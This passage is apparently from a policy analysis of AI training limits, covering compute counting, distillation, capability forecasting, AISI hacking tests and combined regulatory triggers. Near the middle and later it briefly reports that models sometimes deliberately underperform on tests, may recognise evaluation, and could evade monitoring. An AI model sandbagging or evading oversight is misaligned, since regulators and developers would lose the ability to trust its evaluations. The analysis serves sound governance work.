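Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a small training run still limits what a model can do. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared public test results from models trained with different amounts of compute. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. By these figures, models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 14 times as many tokens,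 though Ruiloba Portilla puts the ratio at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and returns diminished for all of them.

This makes it unlikely that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^27 just by working longer. But most of the data come from question-and-answer tests, and the analysis leaves out picking the best of several attempts. On AISI's longer hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. The defenders' evidence is weakest for long tasks, which matter most to a limit on successor models.

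### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. The student may train on text the teacher generated, or learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the one token that came next, so the student can learn more from each example.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured when distillation saves computation, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If the teacher already existed or had other uses, distillation beat ordinary training, up to a limit that rose with the size of the student. If a developer had to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training always gave a better student for the same total compute. The saving comes from reusing the teacher's training, which a count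 of the student's run alone leaves out.

Busbridge and colleagues calculated how best to divide a compute budget of at least 10^25 FLOP among training a student model with more than about 10 billion parameters, running its teacher and training the teacher. Each took about a third. This extrapolates far beyond their experiments, but it suggests that counting only the student's training run could miss about two-thirds of the computation behind the model.

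Distillation matters more for followers than for the leader. *SERA*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, notes that the teacher model's capability largely limits the student's. Distillation is therefore less able to undermine a limit on training the leader's next model. Chinese developers are among the followers already using distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

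### One student under four counting rules

Suppose a developer trains a student with 5 × 10^24 FLOP on the outputs of a teacher that took 2 × 10^26 to train. The teacher has 500 billion active parameters and writes a trillion tokens for the student, which takes 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 10^24, FLOP. Whether the student exceeds a threshold of 10^25 depends on the counting rule:

| What the rule counts | Total for the student (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
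|---|---|---|
| The student's own run | 5 × 10^24 | No |
| The run and the teacher's writing | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Both, plus a tenth of the teacher's training, if it has ten students | 2.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Both, plus all of the teacher's training | 2.06 × 10^26 | Yes |

*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) already uses the second rule, which counts only operations performed for the new model. The paper adds up the compute for the student's training, the teacher's work on the training text, and any text the student generates for its own training, but not the teacher's original training. The rule still misses most of the benefit in the example, because the knowledge in the teacher's text came from a training run 40 times the size of the student's.

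Counting all of the teacher's training catches that benefit but treats small developers harshly. *Nautile-370M*, a 2026 paper, describes a model with 370 million parameters whose developers used 64 donated Google chips for 30 days and then a single small Nvidia machine for RL. Even at their full speed of 275 trillion operations per second each, the Google chips would have provided less than 5 × 10^22 FLOP in that time. But the training data included text from four teachers that anyone can download (*Nautile-370M*). Two of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss models, took 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP between them, by the estimates that Ruiloba Portilla cites. Counting those two alone would put the model more than halfway to the European threshold.

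If a rule counted a teacher model's training compute toward the student's total, any small model that a university trained on the outputs of a teacher above the threshold would be above it too. A rule that counted only the compute used to generate those outputs would hardly affect the university. The larger gpt-oss model has 5.1 billion active parameters, so generating ten billion tokens with it would add only about 10^20 FLOP.

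Dividing the teacher's training compute among its students looks fairer, but it makes each student's total depend on the number of students, which keeps changing. With 100 students instead of ten, the student in the example would have a total of 8 × 10^24 and fall below the threshold, although the model would be the same. Nobody can count the students of a teacher that anyone can download, so a small developer could not calculate its model's total in advance.

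Even an exact figure for the teacher's compute would be only a rough guide to its influence. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and the amount of text it was trained on affect its student's loss only through the teacher's own loss. Two teachers with the same loss are therefore equally useful, even if one took ten times as much compute because its developer used older methods. Beyond a certain point, a stronger teacher produces a worse student. A rule could instead require a capability test for students of very capable teachers, much as the FRONTIER Act's suspension orders would follow a model's outputs without counting compute.

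### Experiments and synthetic data

Before a large run, developers train many smaller models to compare designs and data mixtures. The final model benefits from what they learn, including from failed trials, but the usual estimates of training compute leave out these smaller runs. There are few good measurements of the share of compute they use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes an example disclosure that assigns 64 percent of a company's computing to research on capabilities and 19 percent to serving customers, but these figures only illustrate the format.

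Research papers show the same gap on a small scale. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, from October 2026, compares distillation methods whose selected students took 16.4, 18.8 and 36.9 chip-hours to train. These figures exclude the work of preparing the first method's teacher, including the teacher's own RL. Counting that work could change which method takes the fewest chip-hours.

Developers also use finished models to produce training data, which GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes from serving users. A model works on a problem with a large compute budget, the developer keeps the good solutions, and a new model trains on them until it can solve similar problems with less computation. The new model can then work longer on harder problems and produce data for the next one. This may ease the limit that *SERA* describes, because a model can be a better teacher after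 working for hours than when it answers immediately.

Generating the data can take a lot of computation. If the model with 200 billion active parameters spent 50 million tokens on each of 100,000 problems, it would use about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the European threshold. Simpler data cost much less. *SERA* puts the price of having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write one worked solution to an artificial software problem at about $0.52, so 100,000 solutions would cost about $52,000.

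Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year. The estimate is uncertain, since a different averaging method that excludes one outlying group gives 27-fold. Falling costs make it easier to repeat the cycle of generating data and retraining, but Ruiloba Portilla has no direct evidence of how far developers have taken this.

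### Widening the count

Defenders of compute thresholds can answer that legislators should count more. The European Act already includes synthetic data, and California's law includes RL. The remaining additions differ in who could record them and whether the developer would know the figure before deciding to train:

| Possible addition | Who could record it | Known before the run? |
|---|---|---|
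| Data from the developer's own models | Developer | Yes, for data made beforehand; the rest is an estimate |
| Data from another company's model | Buyer and seller | Yes, if the seller discloses the operations per token |
| The teacher's training | The teacher's developer | Yes, if that developer discloses it |
| Experiments | Developer | Yes, but not which model to assign them to |
| Use after training | Whoever runs the model | No |

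The developer's own logs are the best starting point. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company record all its computing in chip-hours, listing the type of work, chip, model and data for each entry, and that an independent auditor check the records. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies had strong reasons to mislead. That would be accurate enough for a threshold, except for models very close to it. Nobody has yet shown that an audit can achieve this accuracy at a leading company.

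Auditors could also compare the logs with what the chips appear to be doing. Ansari reports that software has distinguished AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Researchers obtained that result with cooperative users and have not systematically tested the software against users who deliberately disguise what they are doing.

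The number of operations used to generate purchased data is harder to calculate. A bill shows how many tokens the buyer received, but the operations per token depend on the teacher model's active parameters, which companies often keep secret. The regulator could publish a standard rate of operations per token or obtain the figure from the seller in confidence. If the teacher model is foreign, the regulator might get neither the operations per token nor the total compute used to train the model.

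Recording an experiment's compute is easier than assigning it to a particular model. If a company uses 10^25 FLOP on research that helps five later models, counting all of it toward each model would put even the smallest at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while dividing it among them requires knowing in advance how many there will be. The same problem arises when a developer generates a synthetic dataset once and reuses it to train student models of several sizes, as in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026). A company-wide total avoids the problem, but it measures research effort rather than the size of a planned model, so it suits a limit on research compute better than a threshold for a single run.

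A wider count would also require legislators to recalculate the threshold, because much of the evidence that compute tracks capability uses narrower estimates of training compute. Small developers would have to keep more records even to show that they were below the threshold. A simple exemption based on the developer's own training run could spare most of them this work, provided that regulators could still designate an unusually capable student model.

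Compute used in running a model is the hardest addition to justify. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of performance should include it, because developers can trade it against training compute. But a total over all users would mostly measure popularity. Running the model with 200 billion active parameters would use as much compute as training it did after about 1.2 million tasks of 50 million tokens each, without making it more capable. The amount used on a single task is more informative, but recording it means monitoring individual requests, and Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, warns that this intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training runs does. There may be no record for models that people run on their own machines.

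Even perfect records of use would come too late for a decision about training, so legislators can only leave a margin in the threshold. Ruiloba Portilla notes that on some tests the first reasoning models performed as well as non-reasoning models trained with ten times the compute. To allow for a gain of that size, a regulator could set a limit at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. This works only while the gains from extra computation stay within a known range. If the next model can extrapolate far beyond its training, the regulator has no past figure for calculating the margin, and testing the current model with very large amounts of computation becomes a better guide than any count of operations.

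## Whether capability can be known before training

A rule that limits the training of a new model has to apply before that model can be tested, however thoroughly the developer has tested its current one. Such a rule can use forecasts of the pretraining loss that the planned compute will produce and of what a model with that loss will be able to do. Developers have forecast loss accurately since at least 2023, but forecasts of capabilities have been much less accurate.

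### From planned compute to loss

When a developer adds compute without changing its methods, loss falls along a regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law:

L = L0 + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. L0 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. The constants a and b determine how large the rest of the loss is and how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. A developer can estimate L0, a and b by training a few small models and fitting the curve to their losses.

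Suppose a developer has trained the three smallest models in the table below, which uses invented numbers. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the gap between the loss and its floor of 0.60 by a fifth.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.50 | 1.10 | Measured |
| 10^22 | 0.40 | 1.00 | Measured |
| 10^23 | 0.32 | 0.92 | Measured |
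| 10^24 | 0.26 | 0.86 | Forecast |
| 10^25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Forecast |
| 10^26 | 0.16 | 0.76 | Forecast |

The three small runs together take about a thousandth of the compute of the largest one, so the forecast is cheap.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results from that run, and the final loss closely matched the prediction.

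Small measurement errors can still matter. If the third model in the example had a loss of 0.93 instead of 0.92, the same calculation would give 0.82 for the largest run instead of 0.76. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Developers can reduce the error by training more small models.

A scaling law also applies to only one way of training. OpenAI's small models used the same methods as GPT-4, and a developer that changes its model's design or data mix has to train new small models. An outsider who knows only the planned compute needs the results from such small models to make the forecast, and extending an old trend is a poor substitute. In the series Pachocki published, OpenAI's loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before, so anyone extending the earlier trend would have expected much less progress in pretraining.

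### From loss to capability

OpenAI also tried to forecast how well GPT-4 would write code. It used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI found that, averaged over the problems, it roughly followed another power law:

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

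OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its forecasts before training ended. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. But OpenAI had to leave out the 15 hardest problems. The formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so it works only for problems that the smaller models solve at least occasionally. A regulator therefore couldn't use it to predict whether a larger model will gain an entirely new skill.

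Some trends also reverse. In one task, models judge whether a bet was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones until GPT-4 did better, so a forecaster who extended the trend would have wrongly predicted a decline.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced where predictability is lost between a model's raw probabilities and its final score on each question. They tested five families of small models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On one science benchmark, the probability of the right answer tracked compute closely for about 90 percent of the questions. That share fell to 40 percent when they compared the right answer only with the listed wrong answers, and it fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

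Whether a model answers a question correctly also depends on the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 4 percent and the most likely wrong answer 3 percent, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives them 8 and 9 percent, so it answers incorrectly even though it gives the right answer twice the probability. To forecast the score, a developer would also have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers, which a scaling law for loss doesn't provide. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that separate scaling laws for wrong answers may be possible, but nobody could list all the wrong answers for an open-ended task such as breaking into a network.

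Averages over many questions are easier to forecast because some of these errors cancel out. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of several sizes trained on data expanded in different ways. The relationship between loss and average score on five fairly simple benchmarks followed a single curve for all the models, so loss alone was enough to predict that score. The models scored near chance on harder tests of mathematics and programming, so the paper instead measures how much probability each model gave to the correct solution, which is informative well before a model can produce that solution.

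These were controlled experiments, and commercial models go through very different later training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar pretraining compute vary widely in performance after later training. The paper therefore forecasts an upper boundary, the score that only the best models reach with a given amount of compute. This is more useful to a regulator than a forecast of the average, because a training limit has to allow for how capable a developer could make the model with good later training.

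*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses measurements from the first 80,000 steps of a training run to forecast benchmark results at 1.4 million steps, which takes about 18 times as much compute. Such a forecast could help a developer decide whether to finish a run, but it comes too late for the decision to start one.

### Forecasting a hard skill from easier ones

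A different approach leaves loss out and uses models that already exist. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. A single combined score accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation between models, and three accounted for about 97 percent. They then linked compute, general capability and a harder task in two steps:

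capability = ν + θ × log(compute)

log-odds of success = α + β × capability

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. The constants ν and θ differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. The constants α and β depend on the task but not on the family.

The second equation produces an S-shaped curve. If each generation of models adds 2 to the log-odds of success, the success rate rises from 2 percent to 12, then 50, then 88. The same gain in log-odds therefore adds 10 percentage points in the first step and 38 in each of the next two. Ruan and colleagues found that several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed such a curve, and that they could predict these abilities from models smaller than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

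Researchers have predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent, using a curve fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. The method is less useful before training because the prediction relied on GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks, which could be measured only after GPT-4 had been trained. To apply it to an untrained model, a regulator would first have to forecast those benchmark scores from compute, using constants that only the developer is likely to know.

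Forecasters can also extend a trend over time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the 80 percent time horizon of leading models on hacking tasks doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports, and newer models then exceeded the projections again. Over a year, the time horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second, so a regulator who relied on the November estimate would have expected a time horizon less than half as long as the February estimate implied.

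### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Long tasks make the forecast harder still. If a task has n steps, a model completes each with probability p, and any failure ends the attempt, then:

success on the whole task = p^n

For a task of 50 steps:

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |

Raising the success rate per step from 90 to 98 percent is enough to turn a model that almost never finishes the task into one that finishes it more than a third of the time. The weaker model would probably fail ten times out of ten, and a tester who recorded only complete successes would have no sign of the coming improvement.

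AISI's tests on The Last Ones, a simulated company network, show this pattern. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, averaged 22 steps, just over a third more, but finished in 3 of its 10 attempts.

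A larger jump followed on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network so far. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, and it took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do.

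The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on tests with several levels of difficulty. FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests complete attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
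| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

These gains are large, but far less abrupt than a change from failing every time to succeeding every time. Someone who had seen the first column would have known the older model already had part of the skill.

The way success rates multiply across steps explains only part of the jump on Zero Energy. Eleven successes in eleven runs would be unlikely if GPT-6 Astra's true success rate were below about 76 percent. If the attack takes 50 steps and GPT-5.6 Sol had a 10 percent chance of completing it, the failure rate per step would have to have fallen from about 4.5 percent to 0.55 percent or less, roughly eightfold. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

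Scores also rose quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On an S-shaped curve, going from 1 to 70 percent takes fewer than three of the equal steps in the earlier example. The jump could therefore reflect fairly steady progress over eight months and several models, but nobody could have known from the launch scores how close the steep part of the curve was.

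### Why tests of a finished model can mislead

Testing a finished model removes the need for a forecast, but the result still depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out the model's best performance. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models, so whether it had reached an 80 percent threshold would depend on which setup the law specified. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its test networks. The model was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

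A model can also fail a test for a reason unrelated to the skill being tested. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way. AISI warned that this failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

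Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. It mostly undermines tests of behaviour, because a model that acts cautiously when it recognizes a test may act differently in ordinary use. Scores on tests of skill are harder to inflate, since a model can't break into a network without knowing how. But these scores can be too low, because researchers have found that models sometimes deliberately perform below their ability. Pachocki, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, expects models to become more aware of both evaluation and training as their loss falls further. If so, these tests will become less reliable as models become more capable.

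A model's success in a test is much better evidence about its abilities than a failure, provided the tester has ruled out cheating, because a failure could reflect a poor setup or a model that didn't use its full ability. A law that stops training only when a regulator has shown a dangerous ability relies on successes, and will sometimes act too late. If the developer instead has to show that the ability is absent, it has to rely on failures, so the law needs a much higher standard of testing.

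Tests also become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent without cheating. Near that ceiling, a large improvement in the model hardly changes its score.

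Both Astra models succeeded on every attempt when AISI first tested them on Zero Energy, so the test now separates them only by speed and cost. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported in July that models were improving faster than hacking tests, shortly before an American deadline for new testing standards.

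The funder Open Philanthropy had warned of this in a call for research proposals, arguing that evaluations were not on track for the role that companies and governments had given them. Sixteen AI companies had signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Commitments of this kind take effect when a model reaches a certain capability, so they work only if the evaluation of that capability is accurate.

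### Testing unfinished versions

Developers can test checkpoints, the versions of a model that they save during training, and stop training if one comes too close to a capability threshold. Anthropic's original 2023 policy required tests for the next level of danger after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. The Frontier Model Forum notes that safety frameworks now set out when developers will test for dangerous capabilities and how the results affect development.

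How often a developer would have to test depends on how quickly the model improves. Suppose a run should stop once a checkpoint succeeds at the 50-step task 5 percent of the time. If the failure rate per step halves between tests, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, success on the whole task rises from 0.5 percent to 8 and then 28, so the developer stops at 8 percent. If the failure rate falls fourfold between tests, the first result above the threshold is 28 percent, and if it falls eightfold, 53 percent. More frequent tests would solve this, and saving the extra checkpoints is easy. But one attempt at a long task can take days, and training continues in the meantime unless the developer pauses it.

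Reinforcement learning (RL) is a more serious difficulty, because a pretrained checkpoint hasn't been through it. In Kaplan's figures, which oaoage reproduces, o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, equivalent to more than a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. A test of a pretrained checkpoint underestimates the final model's capability if later training adds more than the developer allowed for. The developer can give the checkpoint a short course of RL before testing it, but will probably still underestimate what a full course would add.

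Checkpoints taken during RL are closer to the final model, but capability can change quickly even between them. The newer version of Mythos Preview that completed Cooling Tower completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. By the formula for 32 steps, a rise in success per step from 96.3 to 98.4 percent would be enough to produce that improvement.

Researchers hope to find earlier signs of a capability inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studies induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Before a model can do this, it develops an internal component that looks back at the previous token. In five series of small public models, this component never appeared after the ability. In four of the five, it gave warning one to eight checkpoints earlier than the best possible threshold on loss.

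A warning of this kind could help a developer stop a run before tests detect the capability. But researchers already understood how induction works and knew which component to look for. Nobody has found such a component for designing a pathogen or automating AI research. The models were also very small, and one of them lost much of the ability later in training, so even a correct warning does not guarantee that the final model will have the ability.

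### Leaving a margin below the threshold

A rule can also take effect at a capability level well below the dangerous one. Companies already use such margins for early warning. Google DeepMind has lower "tracked" levels, and Anthropic meant its threshold for AI research to be crossed before the danger arises. A training limit would need a margin at least as big as the largest capability gain possible before the next test.

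Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete the 50-step task half the time, which takes a failure rate of about 1.4 percent per step. A rule triggered at 5 percent success corresponds to a failure rate of 5.8 percent per step. Going from the trigger to the dangerous level therefore takes about a fourfold reduction in the failure rate. By the earlier estimate, the reduction from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was about eightfold. A model just below the trigger could then be followed by one well past the dangerous level.

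To allow for an eightfold improvement, the rule would have to take effect when a model still fails 11 percent of steps. Such a model completes the whole task about once in 340 attempts, so a tester who counted only complete successes would need hundreds of runs to detect its ability. Testers would have to score individual steps or use graded tests like Irregular's, on which even weak models earn measurable scores.

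A wide margin also causes more false alarms, because many models that fail one step in nine will be harmless, and their successors may be too. The margin should therefore depend on how fast models are improving, but AISI's estimate of that speed nearly doubled in three months. In six months, the time horizon would grow 1.7-fold if it doubled every eight months, and 2.4-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months. A margin based on the eight-month estimate would already have been too small in February.

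### Judging the successor by its predecessor

The remaining approach is for the regulator to decide whether a developer may train its next model based on the measured capability of its current one. The regulator only has to estimate an upper limit on how much better the next model could be, not forecast a particular score. Barnett's advice that governments should watch current models to decide when to restrain training follows this logic, as does the halt at the Critical level in OpenAI's framework.

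The simplest such rule would forbid training a successor only if the current model had already reached the dangerous level. It would not stop a successor that crossed that level from below, whatever the size of the jump. OpenAI's framework did not halt work on Astra, because the company rated GPT-5.6 only High for hacking. OpenAI then could not rule out the Critical level for Astra and responded by testing its safeguards more heavily. A government that limited training only after a model solved Zero Energy would have made the same mistake, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

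A better rule would subtract the largest plausible jump from the dangerous level. On a capability index, the condition would be:

current model's score + largest plausible jump < dangerous score

Past jumps give some idea of how large the allowance should be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.6 points more than its predecessor on Anthropic's index, so an allowance of 10 points would have been enough. It would have been too small for OpenAI's o1, which scored 15.5 points more than GPT-4o. Both newer models were their companies' first to reason at length, so the size of a jump varies a great deal even when the innovation is similar. A single skill can also improve much more than the index, as the hacking results show, so the regulator would need a separate allowance for each dangerous skill.

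It also matters which earlier model the rule measures from. If the rule compares each new model only with the same company's last one, a company that has released nothing for two years could make a very large jump from a low score. Measuring from the strongest model from any developer would avoid this, but it would also hold back companies whose next model would be far behind the leader. Unreleased models have to count too. In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model was about 7 points ahead of the best one it sold, a gap that would use up nearly half of a 16-point allowance.

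An allowance of that size would have covered the step from GPT-4o to o1. If scores kept rising by 14 points a year, as they have recently, it would also stop training more than a year before the leading model reached the dangerous score, unless the developer or regulator could show that the next step would be smaller.

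## Rules that combine triggers or limit other inputs

To apply an allowance for the next jump in capability, a regulator has to know which developers to ask for test scores and what score counts as dangerous. Koessler and colleagues suggest using training compute to identify the models that deserve scrutiny, and estimates of risk to help set the capability thresholds. A model's capabilities would then determine which safeguards its developer needs before a major step, such as starting a large training run.

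Regulators can derive a capability threshold from a limit on risk. For example, a regulator might decide that AI may raise the yearly chance of a successful attack on a power grid by at most 0.1 percentage points. Analysts then estimate how a model's skills could lead to such an attack and set the capability threshold at the skill level where the added risk passes the limit. If 20 groups attempt the attack each year, AI may raise each group's chance of success by about 0.005 percentage points. If there are really 200 groups, the allowed increase per group is a tenth of that, and a threshold based on 20 groups is far too high.

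Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want them to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They also warn that a binding risk limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. British nuclear regulation, one of their examples from other industries, treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, which leaves the wide range in between to judgement.

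In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose eventually regulating risk directly, with licensed assessors and a ceiling such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Over a year at that ceiling, the chance would be about 11 percent. They like the incentives this would create, because a company could lower its assessed risk by choosing a safer algorithm, even one that is ten times less efficient. But they admit that the assessments would be subjective and take time to prepare, so they would start with simpler limits.

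Amodei's proposed law would also require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports this power but expects contested judgement calls, given the state of the science.

### Kaplan's combination

Kaplan's reply to OpenAI also combines several measures. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan would track three things besides pretraining loss:

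- the overall capability of the fully trained model
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how far AI is speeding up AI research

Loss would give early warning. The capability score would capture gains from reinforcement learning (RL) that loss misses, and a company that made its loss look worse would still have to explain a high score. Testing for evasion relates to Pachocki's worry that models can do more and more without writing down their reasoning. The last measure concerns recursive self-improvement without human oversight, the outcome Kaplan most wants to avoid.

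Anthropic already publishes some related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including the share of its AI research done by AI, how well people can oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. The share of research done by AI is easier to track from month to month than the acceleration it causes. Even with access to internal data, METR found that much of the evidence on acceleration had several plausible interpretations.

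A combination also needs a rule for cases where the measures disagree, as loss and capability did for GPT-4.5 and o3. Suppose there are four measures, each of which wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless models and misses 30 percent of dangerous ones, with independent errors. The rule for combining them then matters more than the quality of any one measure:

| Training stops if | Harmless models stopped | Dangerous models missed |
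|---|---|---|
| One measure is over its limit | 10% | 30% |
| Any of the four is over | 34% | 0.8% |
| All four are over | 0.01% | 76% |

Real measures would have overlapping errors, so combining them would help less than this. For example, a model that deliberately performs badly could distort both its capability score and its evasion test. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) proposes giving AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

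### Regulating the developer

Another approach is to apply the threshold to the company rather than the model. In 2025 Dean Ball, who has criticized compute thresholds, and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating developers based on their size or research spending. SB 53's revenue test and the FRONTIER Act's spending tiers already do some of this, but only in combination with a compute threshold for a single model.

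A spending threshold covers much of what a compute count for one training run leaves out, including experiments, synthetic data and failed attempts. A company that trains its best model more efficiently will usually still be covered, because it will usually spend the savings on more research. Auditors already check company accounts, and a developer knows its budget before the year begins. Spending is a better test than revenue for a laboratory that trains powerful models but sells nothing.

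Sam McCandlish of Anthropic recently said that the Hugging Face incident had escaped regulation because the rules relied on the 10^26 threshold alone, according to IT之家. McCandlish wants rules to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of the training run. A rule that covered every large developer would have applied to OpenAI regardless of the size of the model involved in the incident.

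A spending trigger misses small companies, including any that build a dangerous model cheaply by training on a stronger model's outputs. Companies might also move research into partnerships or separate firms, so the rule would have to count affiliates' spending together. The larger problem for a limit on successor models is that company spending hardly distinguishes one training run from another. If a company spends $5 billion a year on research and trains 20 models, the rule covers all 20, including the harmless ones. Spending can determine which companies a training limit applies to, but the rule needs another trigger to determine when they must stop training.

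### Capping the share of compute for research

The AI Futures Project proposes limiting research itself by letting companies spend only a set share of their compute on making AI more capable. They would use the rest for customers, safety research and monitoring. Lifland explicitly prefers this to Amodei's capability-based law.

Dean and Larsen detail the method's four steps. The company logs every job on its chips. It then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and uses both AI and people to sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. It publishes the share of computing in each category at regular intervals, such as every two weeks, along with its methods and an estimated error rate. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

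The definition of capabilities work is deliberately broad, covering experiments on algorithms and data, the training of stronger models, and any use of AI inside the company for these purposes. It also includes work that helps both safety and capabilities, and the part of customer traffic that the company later trains on. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that there is no crisp boundary and that companies would be tempted to misclassify jobs or do the research on outside chips.

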